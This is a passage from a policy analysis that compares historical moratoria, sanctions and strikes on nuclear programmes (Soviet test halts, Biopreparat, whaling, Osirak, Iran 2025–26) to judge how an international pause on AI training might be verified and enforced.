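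Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower hoped inspections would help open up Soviet society.

By the early 1960s the usual American demand was for 20 inspections a year, which would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three. These figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If some of them were illegal tests and inspectors chose sites at random, the chance of visiting at least one illegal test would be:

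| Illegal tests in a year | 20 inspections | 8 inspections | 3 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | 68% | 35% | 14% |
| 10 | 90% | 58% | 27% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Kennedy's administration treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. That seems reasonable for nuclear weapons, because improving them takes repeated tests. But a single forbidden training run might produce a dangerous AI model, so occasional inspections would deter cheating much less in an AI pause.

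Suspicion weakened the nuclear test moratorium even though nobody had caught the Soviets cheating. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. A month later Robert Komer, a White House official, still argued that the growing risk of secret Soviet tests was the best military reason for the United States to resume testing. Eisenhower had also pushed the limits of the moratorium by approving secret experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

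### The Soviet resumption

The formal American commitment not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but did not do so. The two sides came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to leave the talks and make Moscow seem responsible.

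The Soviet Union was the first to leave the nuclear test moratorium. Khrushchev announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. At a later meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official named Scoville estimated that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had vigorously continued design work since 1958. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks, but his laboratories had so little notice that they learned little from them. He did not resume atmospheric tests until the spring of 1962. The Soviet Union had therefore gained several months by preparing while it was still negotiating.

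A pause on large AI training runs could fail in the same way if it let research and chip purchases continue.

Kennedy condemned the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing and resumed American tests, but he imposed no economic penalty. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The experience also made American officials wary of another informal halt. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed one in October 1961, according to *October 1961*, the State Department's list of documents from that month.

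### China as a holdout from the test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere for years.

China's nuclear programme worried Kennedy. Burr and Montford report that his advisers considered military action against it, and that Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviets might join in. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints, and argued that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had nuclear weapons. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and neither power attacked.

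Of these cases, this is the closest two great powers came to using force against a holdout. The United States and the Soviet Union would both have preferred China not to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China in public, but this did not lead to a joint plan. If the United States and China agreed to pause AI, they might have the same difficulty planning joint action against a holdout that was a partner of one of them.

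### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

On 29 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and repeatedly extended the halt, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests while the halt lasted.

The White House gave its reasons in a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985). It recalled that the Soviets had ended the previous moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, and insisted that the United States had to test to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Officials also thought Gorbachev wanted to court public opinion and divide NATO before his November summit with Reagan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. A year later FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts,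 concluded that his latest extension of the moratorium was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and America.

In a letter of 5 December 1985, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if Reagan joined the halt. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, then began to listen. But it wanted inspections to help enforce two existing treaties that limited the size of tests, rather than a halt to testing. In March 1986 it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to watch a test and examine CORRTEX, an American system for measuring the size of an explosion, according to another statement in the Reagan Library (1986).

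The United States declined to join the Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 mainly because the administration wanted to keep testing, and verification was a lesser obstacle. When the Soviets halted tests in 1958, the United States had stopped too, partly because fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular and some officials thought a halt would preserve the American lead. By 1985 the tests were underground. Better inspections could not have changed the administration's mind, and they might not persuade a government to pause AI development if it thinks it is about to win the race.

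Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests as long as the Soviets refrained, but it dropped the measure before Reagan and Gorbachev met that October. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of the year. When Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, Congress imposed an American one within a year. By then the Cold War was over, so his earlier restraint can explain only part of the change.

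### The renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American field trials had shown that such weapons could kill huge numbers of people, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for that purpose. *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having.

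His decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, did much of the work. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had regarded the American renunciation as a trick.

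### Why the Soviet programme drew no coercion

Western governments did not know enough to act. Factories grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons in similar tanks, and analysts cannot tell the two apart from satellite images. The best clue was an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet story plausible, and the US government could not disprove it.

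The United States was willing to use economic pressure at the time. Two months earlier, President Carter had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. Everyone could see the invasion, whereas the anthrax leak had an innocent explanation. The grain restrictions were also one of Carter's strongest economic measures, and he had already used them.

Firm evidence of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments still complained to Gorbachev only in private, because they wanted his cooperation in ending the Cold War. He let their experts visit four sites in January 1991, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to those experts.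 If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, proof of secret AI work might likewise arrive while they were settling a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan, and the injured side might decide not to raise the matter publicly.

### Threats against whaling countries

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for its member states, voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Any member could exempt itself by filing an objection, and Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did. The United States had the power to punish them, which the commission lacked.

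The U.S. Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al* (1986) explains the two laws involved. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the commerce secretary can certify that a country's fishing weakens an international conservation programme, and the president may then ban imports of its fish. The first five certifications over whaling led to promises of better behaviour but no sanctions. Congress grew impatient and passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment in 1979, which required the American government to cut a certified country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half.

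The threat of a severe penalty led Japan, which caught a great deal of fish in American waters, to negotiate a gradual end to its commercial whaling before the secretary certified it. Under an agreement of November 1984, Japan could kill up to 400 sperm whales in each of the next two coastal seasons and 200 in each of the two after that. In return, it promised to end commercial whaling by April 1988 and withdraw its objection to the moratorium. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required immediate certification, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the secretary could accept the deal instead.

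The halt to commercial whaling was incomplete. Japan began killing whales under an exemption for scientific research and sold the meat. In 1988 President Reagan took away Japan's remaining fishing rights in American waters, but American boats had already taken over most of the catch there, so Japan lost little. He did not ban Japanese fish imports. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

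### Why Norway and Iceland escaped an embargo

Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium but stopped commercial whaling in the late 1980s. It then killed whales for research, and the US commerce secretary certified it in 1990 and again in 1992, according to letters to Congress (Bush Library 1990, 1992). Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and was certified a third time that August.

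In his *Message to the Congress on Whaling Activities of Norway* (1993), Clinton said the United States was deeply opposed to commercial whaling. But he delayed sanctions to exhaust "all good-faith efforts" at persuasion first, as Down To Earth's *Reprieve for Norway* (1993) reported. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, responded by postponing her decision on the next year's quotas until after the International Whaling Commission met in May. Norway then continued whaling, and the United States never imposed the sanctions.

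Iceland accepted the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 but left the commission ten years later. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. In 2014, the U.S. Interior Department certified that Iceland's commercial whaling, through its exports of whale meat, undermined an international wildlife conservation treaty (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Interior Certifies that Iceland’s Commercial Whaling Undermines International Wildlife Conservation Treaty*, 2014). President Obama responded with diplomatic measures but did not impose a trade ban.

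Japan had more to lose than Norway or Iceland. The penalty it faced was also unusually convenient for the United States, because American boats could catch any fish that Japanese boats gave up. An import ban on Norwegian or Icelandic fish would have cost American buyers money and offended a NATO ally. Clinton did use the Pelly Amendment in 1994 to ban wildlife products from Taiwan, over its trade in rhino horn and tiger parts. Taiwan was then outside the world trade agreement, so it could not challenge the ban under it.

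Cutting chip sales to an AI holdout would resemble the import ban more than the fishing quotas, because American companies would lose customers. A government that threatened such a cut would have to convince the holdout that it would accept the loss. Cutting off rented compute would be closer to the fishing quotas, since the operator could sell the same capacity to someone else.

### How the cases compare

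| Moratorium | Who paused first | Could others see compliance? | What a state could gain by continuing | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Soviet Union | In the atmosphere, yes; small underground tests were doubtful | Better warheads | The United States finished its tests, then offered a joint halt |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Mostly | New warheads and confidence in old ones | The United States refused publicly and proposed other inspections |
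| Biological weapons | United States | Hardly at all | A weapon its rivals had given up | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated |
| Whaling | A majority of the IWC | Mostly, by the 1980s | Meat and a small industry | The United States threatened Japan's fishing rights |

The states that moved first in earlier moratoria gave up little. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of nuclear tests when it suspended testing in 1958, Nixon kept US nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones, and most countries that voted to ban commercial whaling no longer practiced it. A state that leads in AI would give up much more by pausing, so its pause would be a stronger signal than any of these.

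States did not always stop what they were doing when others could see it. The United States announced most of its nuclear tests in the 1980s, and Norway published its whaling quotas. But poor visibility made things worse. It allowed the Soviet germ programme to grow and led the Americans to fear secret tests that probably had not happened. Soviet fleets also killed nearly 180,000 whales without reporting them, mostly before international observers began sailing with the fleets in the 1970s.

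No great power in these cases imposed sanctions or used force to make a rival resume what it had stopped. The Americans were glad to see Soviet tests stop, even when they would not stop their own. States used economic coercion only against holdouts, and it worked best when the holdouts valued the activity less than what they stood to lose. These cases support the expectation that a direct rival would leave a pausing state alone. They provide little evidence about how customers and allies would respond, because no foreign industry depended on Soviet nuclear tests the way many companies now depend on American chips and models.

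### Limits of the analogy

These moratoria are not a random sample. McDonnell chose well-documented cases from the early Cold War that included both success and failure, and whaling and biological weapons are famous partly because states resisted or cheated. Pauses that cause no crisis attract less study. In 2022, for example, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Dozens of countries made the same promise, Russia and China did not, and nobody imposed sanctions on them for refusing. A different choice of cases could therefore make pauses look more durable and holdouts less likely to face pressure. American archives are also much more open than Soviet ones, so accounts of Soviet motives rely partly on guesswork. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed a halt in 1958, since the Soviet Union was behind and a halt favoured the country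 that was ahead.

The commercial stakes are far larger in AI than they were in earlier moratoria. AWI, an animal welfare group, valued Iceland's whale exports to Japan at just over $17 million across two years, whereas the Trump administration sees trillions of dollars at stake in AI. Nuclear tests and germ weapons had no customers, so officials who wanted to continue them had to ask governments for money. AI companies have their own revenue and investors, so they could lobby harder against a pause and offer more to a country that refused to join it and agreed to host them.

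The military stakes may also differ. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other in 1961, and another round of tests would not have changed that. If leaders believed that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, they would have more reason to cheat during a pause than Khrushchev had, and more reason to attack a holdout than Kennedy had in 1963.

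## Statistics and recent cases of sanctions and military strikes

The disputes over nuclear testing and whaling are only a few well-known cases, but researchers have also compiled long lists of economic sanctions and a shorter list of attacks on nuclear programmes. Most of the targets were weak states, but the lists are the best available record of how often pressure changes a government's policy and how long governments keep applying pressure before they use force.

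### How often sanctions succeed

The usual estimate is that sanctions work about a third of the time. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 episodes between the First World War and 2000, divided into 204 observations. Each observation received one score from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. The book counts a case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. A case in which the target gave way completely (4) but the sanctions made little difference (2) scores 8 and therefore counts as a failure.

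| Goal of the sanctions | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military power | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Giving up frontier AI would be a major policy change for most holdouts and might also weaken their armed forces, so the rates near 30% are more relevant than the 51%. They are still rough. Elliott, one of the book's authors, warns in her slides *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data are qualitative and the cases very different. The team's statistical models predicted the outcomes poorly, even with twelve economic and political variables.

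The political scientist Robert Pape thinks the true success rate is far lower. An earlier edition of the book had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. In 1997 Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five. He thought that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had conceded nothing in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (Pape, 1998).

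Much of this disagreement is about what sanctions are for. Pape wanted to know whether they could replace force, so he gave them no credit when force decided the outcome. Elliott thought they could also be useful alongside force. Pape's count is more relevant to a government that wants to enforce a pause without a war.

### Threats compared with imposed sanctions

Both of these counts leave out most of the cases in which a threat was enough. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) included them in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* by searching news archives for explicit threats. They found 1,412 cases in which a state threatened sanctions, imposed them or did both. In 567 of these, the sanctions never took effect.

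The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Of the 1,024 cases with a known final outcome, the target gave way at least partly in 384, or 37.5%. Counting negotiated settlements as successes too raises the total to 576, or 56%. If every case with an unknown outcome counts as a failure, these rates fall to 27% and 41%.

Of the 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions took effect. That is a success rate of 46% in cases that never went beyond a threat, compared with 37% in cases where a state imposed sanctions, with or without threatening them first. The difference is smaller than one might expect if sanctions work mainly through threats. It also doesn't show that threats are the better tool, because governments threaten and impose sanctions in different situations.

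Nearly half of the 1,412 cases were trade disputes, where the demand was often small. Another 71 were American threats against members of the International Criminal Court, made because Washington wanted Americans exempted from prosecution. A demand to stop developing AI would be much harder to accept than most of these demands. Cooperation between sanctioning states may help, since targets gave way in 51% of multilateral cases with a known outcome but only 31% of unilateral ones.

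### Why imposed sanctions look less effective than they are

A government that expects to give in to sanctions has good reason to do so before they are imposed. The governments that end up under sanctions are therefore mostly those determined to resist. This creates a selection bias, which can be large.

Suppose 100 governments would each start a forbidden AI project if they had nothing to fear. Sixty of them depend on trade with the pausing states and would eventually give up their projects under pressure, while the other 40 would continue.

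| Stage | Give up | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| They expect sanctions and decide whether to start | 45 | 55 |
| They start and receive an explicit threat | 10 | 45 |
| They suffer sanctions | 5 | 40 |

A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would find 5 successes in 45 cases (11%), and one who also counted explicit threats would find 15 in 55 (27%). Both rates understate the policy's effect, since it stopped 60 of the 100 projects.

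The bias can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Nobody can observe a project that a government decided not to start, so supporters of sanctions may be too quick to credit them with preventing it. If 30 of the first 45 governments had never wanted a project, the policy would have stopped 30 out of 70, or 43%.

### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely. Since then, sanctions have generally failed to halt programmes already under way, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that they have deterred other countries from starting. He supports this with statistics covering 1950 to 2000 and histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure.

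Both depended on the United States for trade and military protection, and Miller thinks this dependence makes a country vulnerable. The countries that went ahead and suffered sanctions had weaker ties to Washington and less to lose, which explains the low success rate. Several scholars who reviewed his later book on the subject found the argument persuasive, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*.

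By the same reasoning, the United States could probably deter Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states from holding out against a pause it backed. Russia and China depend much less on the United States. China also already has a large AI industry, so its case is closer to the programmes that sanctions failed to stop than to those that never began.

A pausing coalition should therefore announce its sanctions before potential holdouts have invested much. It would also need to make the threat believable, as Congress did by writing sanctions into law.

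### The newest data, and the sanctions on Russia

The largest collection of sanctions cases is now the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but excludes sanctions that were only threatened (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that the number of sanctions in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in ten years. The United States imposes almost half of them.

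The compilers judge success mainly from official statements and public documents, although governments that lift sanctions have a reason to claim that the sanctions worked. Of the 455 cases with human rights among their goals, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. The remaining 40% were still in force. The success rate is about 40% if every unfinished case fails, but about 67% among cases that have ended.

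Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one. Felbermayr and colleagues think sanctions seldom make a government, especially an authoritarian one, stop a military operation it has begun. Miller found something similar about nuclear programmes.

Russia is the most useful case for judging how sanctions might affect a great power. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe and their Asian allies imposed what Yalcin and colleagues call the most comprehensive sanctions ever placed on a major economy. They estimate that the measures of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24%, relative to its trade with countries that imposed none. The effect varied widely, and was largest for American and Canadian sanctions and smallest for British and Japanese ones.

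Meanwhile, China and India's share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from about 26% in 2021 to nearly 75% in early 2023. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than Yalcin and colleagues would expect from diverted trade alone. They think the new trade may have offset Russia's losses and perhaps even left it better off, but they advise caution, partly because the war may have made the trade figures less reliable. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine, whether or not the new trade made up for its losses.

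Because so few factories make advanced chips, an AI holdout would find it harder to replace its chip suppliers than Russia did to replace its oil customers. But the coalition would need almost all the chip-producing countries to cooperate. If one of them kept selling to the holdout, as India kept buying Russian oil, the holdout might lose little.

### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

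Attacks are much rarer than sanctions. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German programme. Iran, Iraq and Israel attacked nuclear sites in the 1980s. The United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991 and 1993, and Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Several of these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

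Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also counted serious plans that governments did not carry out, in order to find out what makes an attack more likely. Their data cover 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or to think seriously about it, if three conditions held:

- the two countries had fought each other before
- the country with the programme was highly autocratic
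- the two had very different foreign policy interests.

Past fighting had a statistically significant effect (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), but the standard error is large enough that the effect could be modest or very large. Another team later reproduced these numbers from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgement about which plans were serious.

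Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or foreign criticism deterred attackers. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences to stop an enemy they consider dangerous from getting the bomb. Most of the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can, so the finding is less alarming for relations between them than it sounds.

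China and the United States meet at least two of the conditions. They fought each other in Korea, and their interests differ widely. If the United States were the one pausing, it would also regard China as autocratic. Judged by the same conditions, an attack on a friendly democratic holdout, such as Japan, would be very unlikely.

### Whether bombing Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said it had stopped Saddam Hussein from making plutonium for nuclear weapons. Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later, and that fighting a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been far more dangerous for the United States.

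Critics doubt that Osirak would have produced a bomb. French technicians worked at the site, international inspectors visited it, and its design was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult, but within ten years it was close to being able to build a bomb.

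These two accounts are partly compatible. The attack removed one possible route to a bomb and gave Saddam a stronger reason to find another. Suppose a project needs eight more years and an attack destroys three years of work. The project would then take 11 years at its old pace, but only five and a half if the government's extra effort doubled that pace. In this example, the attack delays the project only if the new pace is less than about 1.4 times the old one.

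Nobody knows the equivalent figures for Iraq, because they depend on what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed Osirak. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) cites Braut-Hegghammer's study and argues that comparisons of ways to stop proliferation should include the dangerous reactions they provoke. An attack on a holdout's data centre could similarly turn a commercial project that inspectors could visit into a secret military one.

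The Iraqi programme ended only after the 1991 war. Bombing alone did not end it, because the coalition did not know about many of the sites. Inspectors found them afterwards, backed by the authority of the Security Council and a strict embargo.

### Iran before June 2025

Iran's enemies tried many other measures before they openly bombed its nuclear sites. An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. European governments negotiated with Iran for several years, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions.

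Sabotage began while the sanctions were still fairly mild. The Stuxnet malware made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible, though neither has officially admitted it. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the next few years. Iran replaced its losses and continued to enrich uranium.

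The strongest sanctions came in 2012, when the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the US threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to a year.

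This apparent success for sanctions depended on both sides keeping the agreement. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons.

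Even before Trump withdrew, many foreign banks were afraid to deal with Iran because other American sanctions remained in force. They had reason to be careful, since BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, possibly by providing export credits and clearer rules about what business is legal. China would have similar doubts about an American promise to lift chip controls in return for a slowdown.

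### The strikes of June 2025

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025. On 12 June, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before another round of talks was due. It bombed nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and scientists.

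The United States joined the strikes on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site near Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Other estimates varied widely:

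| Who made the estimate | When it became public | How far the strikes set Iran back |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | 24 June | A few months |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Late June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| US Defense Department | 2 July | One to two years |

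These estimates measure different things. Iran could have started a few centrifuges within months even if it needed years to rebuild everything it had lost. The most serious doubt was about where its enriched uranium was. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm its location after the attack because Iran suspended cooperation with them in July.

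Israel claimed that Iran was taking steps towards building a nuclear weapon, while American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not. If the American agencies were right, the strikes were preventive.

The uncertainty would be worse after an attack on an AI project, because copies of a model are much easier to hide than uranium.

### The fighting of 2026

European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, about eight months after the strikes that had supposedly destroyed its enrichment programme. Trump also encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, so the new war was about more than nuclear sites and is a poor test of how long the damage from the first strikes had lasted.

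Iran's retaliation was much broader than in 2025, when it gave warning before a limited strike. *Sanctions Update* (2026), published by the law firm Steptoe on 2 March, describes attacks on Israel, on American bases, and on civilian and economic targets in eight Arab countries. The attacks closed the region's three largest airline hubs. Iran also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a mild response just because it received one before.

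Sanctions continued during the war. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that in late May the United States was still adding to a campaign it called "Economic Fury", which it meant to continue until there was a framework for ending the fighting. China would not help the United States isolate the target, and tried to protect its own companies. *Monthly Sanctions Update (May 2026)* mentions a reported Chinese order under rules designed to block foreign sanctions, after Washington had targeted five Chinese oil businesses.

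### Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war also damaged commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, said that "objects" had hit one of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut off the power (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two data centres in the Emirates and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*; Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026; Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

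It is less certain whether Iran was aiming at all three sites. An unsigned online summary, *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. AWS has confirmed the damage but not the motive. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says this may be the first time anyone has targeted data centres in a war.

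The drones could put the computers out of use without destroying them. AWS said the attacks had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Banks, payment systems and delivery services lost access to their software. AWS expected a long recovery.

Cloud companies usually prepare for the loss of one site by keeping others nearby. This protects well against a fire or a power cut, but much less well against an enemy that can attack several sites on the same day. AWS has three groups of data centres in its Emirati region, and customers reported failures in two of them.

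A large training run may need tens of thousands of chips working together, so a power cut at one site can stop the whole run. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and can resume from the latest copy once they have enough chips. The unsigned summary puts the disruption at ten days or more. Ten days would add about 11% to a 90-day run, but Delaney's account of MAIM describes a six-month delay. To cause a delay that long, an attacker would have to destroy the chips or attack repeatedly.

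The Gulf sites were also unusually exposed, because they were within range of cheap Iranian drones and in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia would differ in all of these respects. Data centres that companies move abroad to escape a pause at home are a closer comparison, since they could end up in places that are cheaper to build in and much easier to attack.

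### How long economic measures ran before force

States have not followed a regular timetable from sanctions to force. The table covers the main attacks on nuclear programmes since 1980 that had a clear preceding dispute.

| Attack | Pressure beforehand | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Diplomacy with France, and sabotage widely attributed to Israel from April 1979 | About 2 years |
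| American-led coalition on Iraq, January 1991 | UN embargo over the invasion of Kuwait | 5 months |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | No public demand or sanctions over the reactor | About 6 months after Israel obtained clear evidence |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | UN sanctions from December 2006, negotiation and sabotage | 18½ years |

Economic measures either ran for a very long time or had little to do with the decision to strike. Israel had no significant trade with Iraq or Syria to cut off, and it wanted to attack before either country's reactor contained radioactive fuel, because bombing a fueled reactor could have spread contamination. The United States and its partners had a great deal of economic leverage over Iran, and for many years they believed that sabotage and negotiation could keep it at least months away from a bomb.

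The time available therefore seems to matter more than any rule that sanctions must come first. In Morgan and colleagues' data, half of the sanctions cases with a known end date were over within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. Even a year would be too long if a holdout were a few months from finishing a dangerous model.

Israel attacked Iran while Iran was still negotiating with the United States. Iran already had little reason to trust a promise of sanctions relief, because the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Countries that refuse to join an AI pause may conclude that they should disperse their chips while talks are under way.

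### Why no state has bombed a major nuclear power's programme

No state has openly attacked the nuclear weapons programme of the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France. Rival governments seriously discussed attacking at least two of these programmes, and both were most vulnerable before they had produced many weapons.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some American officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, did not know where all the important Soviet sites were, and expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviets would probably not have a bomb until 1953, so the Soviet test in August 1949 came as a surprise. President Truman's government rejected preventive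 war in 1950. That year the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Eisenhower's government reconsidered the idea and rejected it in 1954.

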